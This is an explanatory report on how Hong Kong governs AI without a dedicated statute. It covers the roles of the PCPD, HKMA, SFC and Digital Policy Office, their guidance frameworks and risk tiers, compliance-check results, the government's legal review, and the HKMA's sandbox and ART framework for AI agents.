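# AI governance in Hong Kong and the place of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority

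## How Hong Kong governs AI without an AI law

Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China with its own legislature, courts and common-law legal system. It has no statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Older laws, mainly on personal data, banking, securities and insurance, apply to AI systems as they would to any other tool. Public bodies have also published a growing amount of guidance, which is not law but explains how they expect organisations to use AI. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank and its banking regulator, is among the most active in issuing such guidance. In 2026 the government began reviewing existing legislation to find where AI had made it inadequate, and by December it was considering new law.

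### Who covers what

No single authority oversees AI in Hong Kong. Several authorities oversee it within their own sectors, according to *AI laws and regulation in Hong Kong*, a guide by the law firm CMS. HSF Kramer, another law firm, names eight government bodies that play some part in this oversight, five of which matter most here.

| Body | Whom it covers | Statute behind it | AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
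| Digital Policy Office (DPO) | Government departments; other organisations if they choose | None that gives it power over private firms' use of AI | Ethical AI Framework; guideline on generative AI |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) | Any organisation that controls personal data | Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO) | Ethical guidance (2021); model framework (2024); checklist for employers (2025) |
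| HKMA | Banks | Banking Ordinance | High-level principles (2019); circulars on consumer protection and money laundering (2024) |
| Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) | Licensed securities and futures firms | Securities and Futures Ordinance | Circular on generative AI language models (2024) |
| Insurance Authority | Insurers and insurance intermediaries | Insurance Ordinance | Statement on chatbots (2023); guidelines promised for 2026 |

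A circular is a letter in which a regulator tells the firms it supervises what it expects of them. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content.

Unlike the other four, the DPO is a policy department with no statutory power to investigate or penalise private firms over their use of AI. It wrote the Ethical AI Framework for the government's own projects and later opened it to everyone else. Other bodies have published guidance for narrower groups. The DPO's *AI Governance in Hong Kong* (2026), a slide presentation from January, includes the Judiciary's guidelines for judges and court staff and a policy statement on AI in financial markets from the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau, which handles the government's financial policy. The Department of Health has a technical reference for medical devices that use AI.

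Some uses of AI fall outside these arrangements. For example, if a furniture retailer uses AI to plan deliveries and the system handles no personal data, none of the four regulators in the table oversees that use, and following the DPO's documents is voluntary. The Competition Commission also offers little oversight here. HSF Kramer had seen no AI-specific guidance or cases from the Commission, which has no consumer protection powers beyond competition law.

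### How guidance acquires force

Ignoring guidance is not an offence, so any consequences come from the law behind it. Suppose a bank gives its customers a generative AI chatbot without testing it properly, and the chatbot discloses one customer's account details to another. Nobody can prosecute the bank for disregarding the PCPD's model framework and the HKMA's circular on consumer protection, but the disclosure itself may break the law.

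The PDPO applies whenever an AI system handles personal data. Its six data protection principles cover the collection of data, its accuracy and retention, its use, its security, openness about policies, and people's access to their own records. The security principle requires an organisation to take all practicable steps against unauthorised access or disclosure. If the PCPD investigates and finds a breach, section 50 allows it to serve an enforcement notice, a written order to put the breach right. Breaching a principle is not in itself a crime, but disobeying the notice is, and a first conviction under section 50A carries a fine of up to HK$50,000 and up to two years in prison. A customer who suffers damage can also sue for compensation under section 66. HSF Kramer notes that organisations must comply with the PDPO even though the PCPD's AI guidance is voluntary.

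Guidance still matters because the PCPD can check organisations against it. In February 2025 the office began checking whether 60 local organisations complied with the PDPO and how far they had put the model framework into practice. It reported in May 2025 that it had found no contravention of the ordinance. This is weak evidence that the arrangement works, because the organisations may have been careful, or the PDPO's duties may be general enough for most ordinary uses of AI to satisfy them.

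The same bank must also satisfy the HKMA, which applies a broader legal test. Under the Banking Ordinance, a bank needs the HKMA's authorisation and must continue to meet the minimum criteria in the Seventh Schedule. These include adequate systems of control, directors and a chief executive who are fit and proper, and business conducted with integrity, prudence and professional competence. The HKMA can examine a bank's books, attach conditions to its authorisation and, in serious cases, revoke it. The criteria do not mention AI, but the HKMA uses circulars on AI to tell banks in advance what it will regard as adequate control. A bank that ignored a circular and then harmed its customers would struggle to argue that its controls were sound.

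Securities firms are in a similar position. The SFC licenses only those it considers fit and proper. Under section 194 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, it can reprimand a firm for misconduct, suspend or revoke its licence, and fine it up to HK$10 million or three times the profit gained or loss avoided, whichever is greater. Section 193 requires the SFC to consider its published codes and guidelines when it judges whether conduct harms the investing public. Although a circular is less formal than a code, CMS reports that the SFC expects firms to review their controls and ensure "full compliance" with its 2024 circular on generative AI.

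It is hard to establish how often any regulator has used these powers over AI. CMS describes the HKMA and the SFC as actively enforcing AI governance but cites no case, and supervisors apply much of their pressure on firms in private. There is better evidence that banks respond to requests. In September 2024 the HKMA asked banks with significant operations in the city to study using AI to monitor for money laundering, and HSF Kramer records that 48 had done so by November 2025.

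The DPO has no such means of enforcing its documents, although some of the wording implies that it does. The office's presentation sorts generative AI into four tiers of risk and assigns "full prohibition" and legal liability for development or deployment to the highest tier. A voluntary guideline cannot create either, so a developer who ignored the top tier would face liability only where an existing ordinance already forbade the conduct.

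### The review of existing law

The Department of Justice is responsible, for now, for the question of whether the older laws are good enough. The Chief Executive, who heads the Hong Kong government, announced an interdepartmental working group in the 2025 Policy Address, the government's annual statement of its programme. *SJ convenes Steering Committee meeting on establishment of Inter-Departmental Working Group*, a government press release of 6 March 2026, describes how the group works. Each policy bureau first reviews the laws in its own field for loopholes and then proposes remedies. The Department of Justice keeps the bureaux focused and, after the preliminary study, coordinates them on problems that involve more than one bureau. A steering committee convened by the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, supervises the work.

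This design follows the existing division of labour, which makes sense for finding faults within a statute. Problems that belong to no bureau are easier to miss, and catching them depends on the department's coordination at the second stage. In a September speech to company lawyers, Lam (2026, *Speech by SJ at ALB Hong Kong In-House Legal Summit 2026*) said the review would cover data privacy, intellectual property in AI-generated works, and the cybersecurity risks of AI-enabled fraud.

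On 2 December, Lam told a forum in Hong Kong that the working group had finished a preliminary review of more than 600 existing laws since March and that the government was considering new legislation or amendments to improve the law on AI. The mainland news outlet Jiemian (界面) reported the speech in *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026), which does not identify the laws that need changing. In March, by contrast, the government had told legislators that it had not decided whether to address any individual issue through legislation.

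### What the government has decided and what it is studying

Between those two statements came the Policy Address of 16 September 2026, which turned risk governance into a programme. The Information Services Department's *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026), an official summary, describes seven lines of action:

1. Fight crime that uses AI. This includes studying legislation on deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) and creating a power to remove suspected financial scams from the internet.
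2. Strengthen protection for users who are minors.
3. Encourage the market to assess the ethical risks of AI.
4. Promote safe and orderly use of AI across industries.
5. Study legal liability for accidents that AI products cause.
6. Study the effects of AI on employment.
7. Issue guidelines for managing AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks of several steps with limited human direction.

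The firm decisions so far concern administration. The Chief Secretary, Chan Kwok-ki, who ranks second in the government, coordinates the programme. A coordinating group under Chan first met in November. Its task is to steer the bureaux in their reviews of AI's risks, governance and safety, according to 东方财富网's *香港召开AI风险管治统筹工作组首次会议* (2026), a news item on a mainland financial site. The group is separate from the Department of Justice's working group, which deals with legislation. The DPO will also gain an AI Commissioner to help the bureaux carry out the programme. 陳 (2026) reported in *林定國：法改會檢視AI色情及詐騙罪案法律* that open recruitment would start in the second quarter of 2027.

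Two further decisions affect people outside government. The DPO and the Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute, a new public body, will publish the guidelines on AI agents. The DPO will also demand a strict declaration of compliance with government requirements whenever the government buys an AI product, as the Chief Executive, John Lee, announced in the Information Services Department's *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026). The second measure may be the stronger, because suppliers that want the contract must comply even without a statute.

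The Policy Address promises a power to remove online scams. The Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau planned to consult the public before the end of 2026 on improving the legal framework, apparently for this purpose.

Three larger questions remain under study, one of which is AI-assisted crime. A subcommittee of the Law Reform Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law, is examining offences committed using computers. It will consult the public on deepfake pornography and online fraud, and the government will consider legislation in light of its recommendations. The Standard's *Govt sets up task force to review AI legal frameworks* reports that Lam promised legislation on deepfakes "at an appropriate time" but gave no date.

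A task force under the Department of Justice's working group will examine children's use of social media, including their interactions with AI, and whether the risks call for legislation or administrative measures. Lam has shown some preference for measures other than legislation. In a Legislative Council debate on 8 October, he called law one choice among several and said that handbooks for children, teachers and parents would be more flexible, as reported in the 香港商報's *林定國：將成立專責小組 研究運用AI產品造成損害的法律責任*.

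Liability is the most open of the three questions. Another task force will examine who should pay when an AI product causes harm and whether existing law can settle the matter. The courts have given little guidance. In *Yeung v Google*, a 2014 case that HSF Kramer describes as a rare example of its kind, a businessman sued over defamatory suggestions that appeared when users typed his name into the search engine. The Court of First Instance let the claim proceed because Google was arguably the publisher of its automated system's output. No reported appeal has finally resolved the case. Courts can therefore extend existing law to automated output, but more than a decade later companies and claimants still do not know how far.

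### Guidance or legislation

The department that writes much of Hong Kong's AI guidance also makes the official case for it. In *Speech by the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy, Mr Daniel Cheung, JP*, Cheung (2026) contrasted Hong Kong's "risk-based, flexible governance framework" with stringent, one-size-fits-all rules. Part of the argument is that guidance can be tailored to each sector by the regulator that knows it. The risks of a medical device that keeps learning after its sale, which fall to the Department of Health, differ greatly from those of a bank's chatbot, which fall to the HKMA. Another part is that guidance leaves room to innovate, since a firm can try a new use of AI without first establishing that a statute permits it.

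Speed is probably the best argument for governing AI without a dedicated law, and Hong Kong's record supports it. In July 2024 the government consulted on a copyright exception that would let developers train AI models on protected works. By February 2025 it had concluded that the exception was necessary, and it aimed to introduce a bill in the first half of that year. HSF Kramer, whose account runs to March 2026, knew of no further announcement. The PCPD, by contrast, needed no bill to publish an alert in March 2026 on the privacy risks of AI agents such as OpenClaw, with advice on handling personal data.

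The call for legislation has come mainly from the Legislative Council. In March 2026 one of its members, Elizabeth Quat, asked whether the government would study a dedicated law on all AI-generated content, with compulsory labels and stronger regulation of online platforms. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6* records the reply that existing ordinances on indecent photographs and personal privacy apply whether or not someone used AI to make the material. That is a fair answer about punishment after the event, but it does not address the duty to label content before any harm occurs, and the reply cited no existing law that imposes one. In August a policy paper by the LegCo Secretariat, the legislature's staff, recorded other members' concern about deepfake pornography, disinformation and impersonation, along with their suggestion of a dedicated law.

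Neither Quat nor the members in that paper asked for a general AI statute, but the structure of the present system supports a broader argument than theirs. The PDPO binds those who control personal data, so a company that develops a model has no duties under it just for developing it. Harm that involves neither personal data nor a licensed financial firm can fall outside every regulator's remit. Where the PDPO does apply, the PCPD's usual remedy for a breach of its principles is an order to correct the breach, and a criminal penalty applies only if someone disobeys that order. A careless firm outside finance has much less reason to follow guidance, though careful firms will follow it anyway.

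Lam's position lies between the two camps. *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026), from the news agency 香港中通社, summarises a June interview in which Lam said that harmful applications such as deepfake fraud might need legislation, while guidelines or public education could deal with some other areas, depending on the degree of risk. The way guidance works supports at least the first half of that view, because it influences organisations that have a licence, a reputation or a government contract to lose, and a fraudster who copies someone's face has none of these. The harder cases, which the task force on liability has still to work through, involve legitimate companies whose products cause damage that no regulator is responsible for preventing.

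## The guidance that applies across all sectors

Three documents give advice on AI to organisations in any sector. The DPO publishes the Ethical AI Framework and a guideline on generative AI, and the PCPD publishes a model framework for protecting personal data. They overlap, and a company that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions could follow all three. But they classify AI systems by risk differently, so a system that needs close supervision under one may need much less under another.

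### The Ethical AI Framework

The government drew up the Ethical AI Framework in 2021 for its own projects. The Digital Policy Office has removed or adjusted government-specific terms in the current version, the *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). It is intended mainly for the IT planners, system analysts, system architects and data scientists who run IT projects that use AI.

The framework has twelve principles. The DPO treats two as the foundation for the rest: transparency and explainability; and reliability, robustness and security. If a system behaves unpredictably, for example, nobody can verify that it treats people fairly. The other ten are: fairness; diversity and inclusion; human oversight; lawfulness and compliance; data privacy; safety; accountability; beneficial AI; cooperation and openness; and sustainability and just transition.

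These principles are too broad to answer most practical questions, so the DPO also sets out who is responsible for applying them. The project team develops the system, evaluates its risks and records the results. A steering committee and a project assurance team review that work and decide whether to approve the system. Above them, an IT board, or the chief information officer if there is no board, reviews and monitors high-risk systems. An ethics committee, which may include outside advisers, can assist.

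A practice guide for project teams covers six stages: strategy, planning, choice of technology and suppliers, development, deployment, and operation. Much of its advice is ordinary good engineering, such as checking that a system that counts pedestrians on video can handle someone on a bicycle or in a mask. Before deployment, the team should arrange for people or older methods to take over if the system fails. The organisation should also tell users in advance when they will be dealing with AI, and plan what to do with the data when it retires the system.

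The main working tool is the AI Application Impact Assessment, a template with 58 numbered questions. Before answering them, the team checks whether any of eight descriptions fits the system:

- It operates in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation.
- It brings AI into a social domain where Hong Kong has not used it before.
- It has a high degree of autonomy, works in a complex environment or critical information infrastructure, and makes automated decisions that significantly affect people.
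- It uses sensitive personal information, such as health or biometric data.
- It makes complex decisions.
- It systematically observes or monitors people.
- It evaluates or scores individuals.
- It processes personal data on a large scale or combines data sets.

A single match makes the project high-risk, and the IT board or chief information officer should endorse it before work begins. If there is no match, the steering committee and assurance team can endorse it. The team completes the rest of the assessment in either case.

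Suppose a shopping centre wants to use cameras to track how visitors move between shops. This is systematic monitoring, so the project needs senior endorsement at the start. The team begins the assessment by answering questions about the system's purpose and expected benefits. It answers more questions during design and development, and the rest before launch, updating its earlier answers each time. Once the system is running, a maintenance team reviews the assessment every year or whenever there is a major change. If the project team has skipped a recommended practice, such as testing for bias, it should either plan a remedy or explain in writing why the project should continue. The steering committee and assurance team then decide whether the project can proceed.

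The organisation judges its own answers to the assessment, which are qualitative, and no outside body has to approve the result. A high-risk label means a project needs more senior approval, but it does not prohibit the project. The label also applies very widely, because the DPO's examples of scoring individuals include building marketing profiles from people's use of a company's website. If so many routine projects need senior approval, senior staff may start to give it as a matter of course. The work is also harder for small organisations, few of which have a steering committee, an assurance team and an IT board to share it.

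### The PCPD's model framework

Many organisations buy AI from a supplier instead of building it. The PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (2024) is for organisations that procure AI and handle personal data when they adapt or run it. The PCPD's earlier *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of AI* (2021) is for those that build their own models.

The framework has four parts, which a company can follow in order. Under the first part, on strategy and governance, a company that wants to buy a system for screening job applicants decides what it will use AI for, lists its AI systems, and identifies uses too risky to allow. A committee led by a senior executive oversees each system from purchase to retirement and reports to the board. The company also needs to settle who is responsible for the applicants' data. If it decides which data the system processes,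 it is probably the "data user", which has the main duties under the PDPO. A supplier that only provides the platform is probably a "data processor", and the company must use a contract or other means to make the supplier protect the data.

The second part covers risk assessment and human oversight. Staff from different departments assess the system when the company buys it and again after any significant update. They consider the amount, sensitivity, quality and security of the personal data. They also consider how the system could affect people, how likely, severe and lasting any harm would be, and whether the company can reduce it.

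The assessed risk then determines how closely people should supervise the system. For high-risk systems, the PCPD recommends a "human in the loop", where people keep control of the decision so that they can prevent or correct errors. Systems with minimal or low risk may act without human intervention ("human out of the loop"). For systems between these levels, people oversee the system and intervene when necessary ("human in command").

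The tool for screening job applicants should have a human in the loop, because the PCPD lists the assessment of job applicants among the uses that may carry higher risk. The others are real-time biometric identification, decisions on eligibility for welfare, automated credit decisions and AI-assisted medical imaging. The risk depends on the effect on the individual. A credit assessment tends to be riskier than personalised advertising because it can lead to someone being refused a loan, and a chatbot that replies directly to customers is riskier than a translation tool for internal use. The same software can therefore need different supervision depending on how it is used.

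Human review of each result achieves little if the reviewer always agrees with the system. The PCPD warns against oversight that is "merely a gesture" and recommends that reviewers have the training to interpret the system's output and the authority to reject it. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer.

The middle level, human in command, is the weak point. The PCPD says organisations may consider it where a human in the loop is not "cost-effective or practicable". A company with thousands of applicants could argue that reviewing every rejection is impracticable, even though the PCPD says elsewhere that a high-risk system should have a human in the loop. The framework does not explain how to resolve that conflict.

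In the third part, the company prepares its data, adapts the system if necessary, tests it and monitors it. It should use no more personal data than the task requires. In the PCPD's example, a fashion retailer may need customers' past purchases and browsing histories to adapt a chatbot that recommends clothes, but does not need their names or contact details. The company with the screening tool should check whether its data under-represents some groups of applicants, and set some data aside for testing. An incident plan should name the people who can stop the system if it causes harm. They should restart it only after confirming they have minimised the risk of further harm.

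The fourth part deals with communication. The company should tell applicants that it uses AI, explain the main factors behind a decision where feasible, and give them a way to ask for human intervention. It should also consider letting them opt out. The PCPD accepts some secrecy where openness would defeat the system's purpose, for example when customers could use an explanation of a fraud detector to evade it.

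The framework covers only systems that involve personal data, and it leaves each organisation to decide when a risk is high. It influences suppliers mainly through buyers' choices and contracts. A large employer can negotiate for information about how a model works, but a small shop that subscribes to a standard product has little bargaining power.

### The generative AI guideline and its risk tiers

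The Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) also covers the developers that the model framework leaves out. The government-funded Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center prepared it for the office, which released the first version on 15 April 2025. The current version, 1.1, is dated December 2025.

The guideline divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users. Developers, who build and maintain models, should set up teams for data, algorithms, quality control and compliance. They should test models against attacks and put irremovable watermarks or embedded codes in high-risk output such as deepfakes and images of identity documents. Service providers, who turn models into products for the public, should choose models that comply with Hong Kong law, run small pilots before a wide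 launch, label generated images and videos, and let users keep their data out of future training. Users should check what a model produces, disclose that they used AI, and take responsibility for what they pass on.

The guideline also has a four-tier classification of risk:

| Tier | Examples in the guideline | What the tier calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that cause harm or affect human safety; subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for development or deployment |
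| High | Healthcare diagnostics; autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessments; a human in the loop; real-time monitoring |
| Limited | Recruitment tools; educational AI | Transparency; a way for users to opt out; annual compliance audits |
| Low | Spam filters; creative tools | Self-certification |

*Hong Kong released GenAI Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the tiers resemble the European Union's approach. The EU, however, has put its categories into a statute, the AI Act. The DPO has adopted regulatory terms without the institutions needed to put them into practice, and its guideline names no body to carry out the conformity assessments. Some of the examples also fit poorly, because spam filters and autonomous vehicles are not mainly tools for generating content.

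The December revision seems to have softened the language. In April 2025 Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, described the tiers as a "proportionate regulatory approach", while version 1.1 calls them a "proportionate governance approach". The new wording suits a voluntary document better, but the top tier still carries "full prohibition" and legal liability. Digital Policy Office slides from January 2026 still used the heading "Regulatory Strategy".

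The prohibition in the top tier depends largely on existing law, which probably covers the guideline's examples of illicit uses, such as instructions for making explosives, fake media for fraud, and malicious code. A company can also adopt the prohibition as an internal rule, enforce it through staff discipline, and write it into contracts with suppliers. A government department could write it into its own supplier contracts too.

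The DPO puts subliminal manipulation in the top tier but cites no Hong Kong law against it, which shows the limits of this approach. The tier's definition is also too loose to enforce. Autonomous vehicles plainly affect human safety, which would place them in the top tier, yet the DPO uses them as an example of high risk, a lower tier.

The DPO places recruitment tools in the limited tier, which does not call for a human in the loop, whereas the PCPD treats the assessment of job applicants as potentially high-risk. Under the DPO's guideline alone, an employer could let software reject candidates if the employer disclosed this, offered an opt-out and arranged an annual audit. Employers would do better to follow the PCPD, because recruitment tools almost always handle personal data and the PCPD enforces the law that protects it.

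### Staff use and AI agents

Both frameworks are written for organisations that have decided to adopt an AI system, but employees often make that decision themselves, for example by pasting a customer's letter into a public chatbot to draft a reply. In March 2025 the PCPD published a checklist to help employers write a policy on staff use of generative AI. The Digital Policy Office incorporates the checklist's items into the generative AI guideline. Under the checklist, the policy should specify which tools, devices and uses are permitted, who may use the tools, what information they may enter, and how they may use and store the output. It should also require staff to review the output, explain how to report a data breach, and state the consequences of breaking the rules. The employee with the letter would then know before pasting it whether the chatbot was allowed and whether to remove the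 customer's name.

AI agents raise a different problem because they can act as well as write. An agent might read a user's email, book a restaurant and pay for it. In August 2026 the PCPD (2026) published guidance on protecting personal data when using agents, which supplements the model framework. The guidance applies to organisations and, in part, to individuals who process personal data with agents. Its security checklist draws on a mainland Chinese standard for AI agents published the month before.

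The PCPD points to several risks. Agents often have wide access to files, emails and passwords by default. An add-on may contain malicious code that lets a hacker take over the user's account. An agent may also combine data from several sources and use it for a purpose nobody consented to. When several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others. The organisation remains responsible for complying with the PDPO because an agent is not a legal person.

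Much of the advice therefore concerns permissions. An organisation should give an agent only the access it needs for the task, never administrator rights, and keep it separate from other devices and servers. It should log what the agent does, which tools it uses and what data it consults. The checklist covers the agent from selection to removal, including clearing old conversation records and long-term memory.

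The guidance also makes human oversight more specific. The model framework sets oversight mainly for a whole system, but a single agent can perform both trivial and dangerous actions. The PCPD now recommends human control over high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as sending personal data to a third party, permanently deleting it or changing a system's configuration. An agent could sort a clinic's appointment requests by itself but would need approval before sending a patient's records to an insurer. This refinement is sensible, but it depends on the organisation identifying the dangerous actions in advance.

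*Agentic AI and data privacy*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, treats the guidance as a signal of what the PCPD considers compliant. The guidance does not cover agents that handle no personal data. The guidelines on AI agents that the government promised in September could cover them.

### Evidence of uptake

The PCPD's compliance checks provide the most detailed evidence on whether organisations follow any of this advice. The PCPD began the third round in January 2026 and reported the results in May in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). It examined whether 60 organisations in 16 sectors complied with the PDPO when using AI, and how far they had adopted the model framework and the staff checklist. Half of the organisations had more than 500 employees, and 22 had fewer than 100.

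Fifty-seven of the 60 (95%) used AI daily, compared with 80% in the 2025 round. Only 24 of them collected or used personal data through AI, and most of the governance findings concern those 24.

| Practice | Organisations out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Assessed the risks of their AI systems | 24 |
| Tested systems before putting them into use | 23 |
| Kept a human in the loop | 19 |
| Had a governance structure for AI | 19 |
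| Had a policy on staff use of generative AI | 17 |
| Consulted the PCPD's AI guidance | 15 |
| Carried out regular audits or independent assessments | 15 |
| Discussed AI at board level | 13 |
| Had a policy on AI | 12 |
| Mentioned AI when telling people how they would use their data | 7 |

The other five organisations that did not keep a human in the loop used human in command. Every organisation that had consulted the model framework kept a human in the loop. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the framework led them to do so, because careful organisations may be more likely both to read guidance and to supervise their systems.

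The PCPD again found no contravention of the PDPO. The last row of the table helps to explain how organisations can pass the checks without following all the guidance. All 24 gave people a statement of why they were collecting personal data and who might receive it, but only seven of the statements mentioned AI. The PCPD recommends disclosing the use of AI but evidently did not treat the omission as a breach. Its August guidance on agents may signal a stricter approach, since it presents such disclosure as a way to meet the PDPO's notification requirements.

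Some results were worse than in 2025. The share of organisations that had discussed AI at board level fell by about 25 percentage points, and the share with an AI policy fell by about 13. With only 24 organisations, a 25-point fall is about six organisations. The PCPD had also added five sectors, including logistics and property management, so the decline may reflect the change in the group rather than a loss of interest among directors.

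The checks cannot show how common good practice is across Hong Kong. The PCPD did not explain how it chose the organisations or how far it verified their answers, and large employers probably make up a much greater share of the 60 than of the economy. The results also do not show whether oversight works. A company may report a human in the loop even if its reviewer approves hundreds of decisions an hour, and the published figures do not include how often reviewers overruled a system. The detailed findings exclude the 33 organisations that used AI without handling personal data through it. The PCPD reported only on the use of its own guidance, so the checks do not show how many organisations follow the DPO's framework or guideline.

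## What the HKMA and the SFC expect of financial firms

Banks face closer attention than most of the organisations in the PCPD's checks. The HKMA supervises all banks continuously and takes an interest in their AI systems whether or not those handle personal data. It has been telling them what it expects of their use of AI since 2019. The SFC set out its expectations of securities firms later, mainly in a circular of November 2024.

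The Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB) set a common policy for both regulators in October 2024. Its *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market* (2024) supports the use of AI while addressing its risks. Under the statement, financial firms should have a strategy for governing AI, match their controls to the risk of each use, and keep people overseeing the systems. The FSTB leaves the detail to the regulators.

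### The 2019 principles

In November 2019 the HKMA sent the chief executives of all banks twelve principles on AI. The first is that directors and senior managers remain accountable for decisions made by AI, as Asian Private Banker reported in *HKMA stresses senior management accountability for AI-driven decisions*.

Seven principles deal with design and development. A bank needs staff with enough expertise, good data, rigorous validation (testing that a model does what the bank intends) and records that auditors can follow. It should be able to explain the system's results to a degree that suits the use, supervise outside suppliers, and make sure the system is ethical, fair and transparent. The last four principles, which apply mostly once the system is running, are regular review, data protection, cybersecurity, and a plan for when things go wrong. A bank that scores loan applicants with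 AI would therefore test the model before launch, keep a record of how it produced each score, and have another way to assess applicants if the model failed.

A few days later the HKMA issued a second set of principles, on protecting consumers when banks use AI and big data. They fall under four headings: governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy. The two sets overlap, but the first is mainly about whether a bank controls its systems and the second about how it treats its customers.

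### Generative AI and bank customers

In August 2024, the HKMA issued a circular applying the four consumer headings to generative AI. The circular builds on the 2019 principles, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *HKMA Stresses Accountability, ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ in Generative AI Banking* (2024). It covers customer-facing systems such as chatbots. Generative chatbots can invent plausible but false answers, unlike older software that chose from a list of approved replies.

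The board and senior management are accountable for all decisions driven by generative AI. Early in the deployment of a customer-facing system, a human in the loop should keep control of decisions and make sure the output is accurate and not misleading.

Under the fairness principle, the system should produce objective and consistent results. Customers should be able to opt out and deal with a person, as far as practicable. If a bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should let customers have the system's decisions reviewed.

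Under disclosure, the bank should tell customers that it is using generative AI, what for, and what the system's limitations are.

On data privacy, banks should comply with the PDPO and take account of the PCPD's guidance on AI. The guidance is voluntary, but a bank that neglects it may have to explain itself to its own supervisor as well as to the PCPD.

One weakness is the phrase "early stages", which lets banks judge when a system has matured enough to need less human involvement. A bank that wants to save on staff has a reason to make that judgment early.

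Hong Kong's generative AI guidelines for banks are not legally binding, as Shen notes in *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks*, but banks are under more pressure than that suggests. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, warned that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused problems with a bank's internal controls.

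Even the HKMA's invitations carry some weight. The HKMA's *Keynote Speech at ALB Hong Kong Regulatory and Compliance Summit 2026* (2026) refers to a March circular "inviting all banks" to review their business models in light of AI and other technologies. Linklaters' *Asia financial regulatory bulletin April 2026* (2026) reports that the HKMA had issued "expectations" that banks would develop formal long-term plans. A bank's compliance department would probably also read the circular as setting expectations.

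The HKMA also follows up on some of its requests. In a June 2026 circular, it told banks that had submitted plans for using AI against money laundering to keep those plans under review, and to report progress and new uses when asked (HKMA, 2026). It also announced a workshop on using AI agents for this work.

### What the sandbox contributes

The HKMA learns about new uses of AI partly through its Generative AI Sandbox, a controlled setting in which banks try out systems before using them more widely. It launched the sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park that supplies the computing power. According to the HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024), the sandbox is meant to support trials, especially in risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. It is also meant to give participants early feedback from supervisors and produce lessons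 that the HKMA can turn into guidance for other banks.

| Round | Uses | Participants | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 15 | 10 banks | Trials ran in 2025 |
| Second cohort | 27 | 20 banks, 14 technology partners | Trials had ended by October 2026 |
| Sandbox++ | 36 | 30 financial institutions, 27 technology partners | Selected in August 2026 |

When the trial's first cohort, of ten banks, ended in October 2025, the HKMA published the lessons in *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). In the covering circular, the HKMA (2025) encouraged every bank to review the report, which it said would help them prepare data, fine-tune models (train them further for a particular task), evaluate their output and monitor the models in use.

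The trials also led to Project Noor, in which the HKMA is working with the Bank for International Settlements Innovation Hub and other regulators. The HKMA (2025) said the project aims to produce a toolkit for explaining AI.

The second cohort was larger, with 27 uses that the HKMA chose from more than 60 proposals. More than 60% of these uses explored AI agents. The HKMA saw the industry shifting from experimenting with AI to deploying it securely and reliably. According to 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, HSBC completed two sandbox tests. One turned text into sign language for customers with hearing loss, and the other looked for deepfake photographs and altered documents during identity checks.

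That figure shows where ambitious banks are heading, but it is weak evidence of how many banks already use agents with customers. The HKMA selected the participants, and a bank is likely to be more careful in a trial that its supervisor is watching.

In March 2026 the HKMA, the SFC, the Insurance Authority and the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority, which regulates workplace pensions, opened the sandbox to firms across their sectors. Their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) went to banks, securities firms, insurers, insurance brokers and pension trustees. Cheng's *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (2026) gives the size of the expanded programme, called Sandbox++. The expansion should help with products that fall under more than one regulator, since the same AI system might discuss a customer's savings, shares and insurance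 in one conversation.

### The ART framework and AI agents

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA announced that the second cohort's trials had produced positive results and published a framework called ART (accountability, resilience and trust). Arthur Yuen, an HKMA deputy chief executive, called the move from generative AI to agents an important new stage for banking, 卢 reported. He said ART would give banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly, and linked it to clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight.

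Agents make each of these harder. If a chatbot misstates a transfer fee, the bank can correct the answer, but an agent with permission to make the transfer may have sent the money before anyone notices the mistake. Several suppliers may also have provided parts of the system, which makes it less clear who should have prevented the error.

Yuen had explained the HKMA's thinking on automation at a bankers' summit in September, as 香港商報's *金管局阮國恒：前沿AI風險不容低估 關注銀行有效管治AI* (2026) reported. Yuen said AI had moved from assisting to acting, but banks did not have to automate every process. The right degree of automation depends on the process's purpose and risk, and on the consequences of an error. People should lead the process, not just take part in it.

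ART, like the circulars, takes its force from the HKMA's powers under the Banking Ordinance and is not itself legislation. Its three themes have clear precedents. Accountability was the first principle of 2019, resilience combines cybersecurity and contingency planning, and trust depends on the fairness and openness that the HKMA already expected. As 卢 reported it, the HKMA's announcement did not withdraw any earlier circular, so a bank would be wise to follow ART and the circulars together.

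The HKMA has done the most to define resilience in specific terms. In a circular on cyber threats that use AI, the HKMA (2026) described a new framework for testing how well banks respond to and recover from a breach, whereas existing schemes concentrate on preventing and detecting attacks. The HKMA is developing the tests with the Hong Kong Association of Banks and planned a first run with selected institutions in late 2026.

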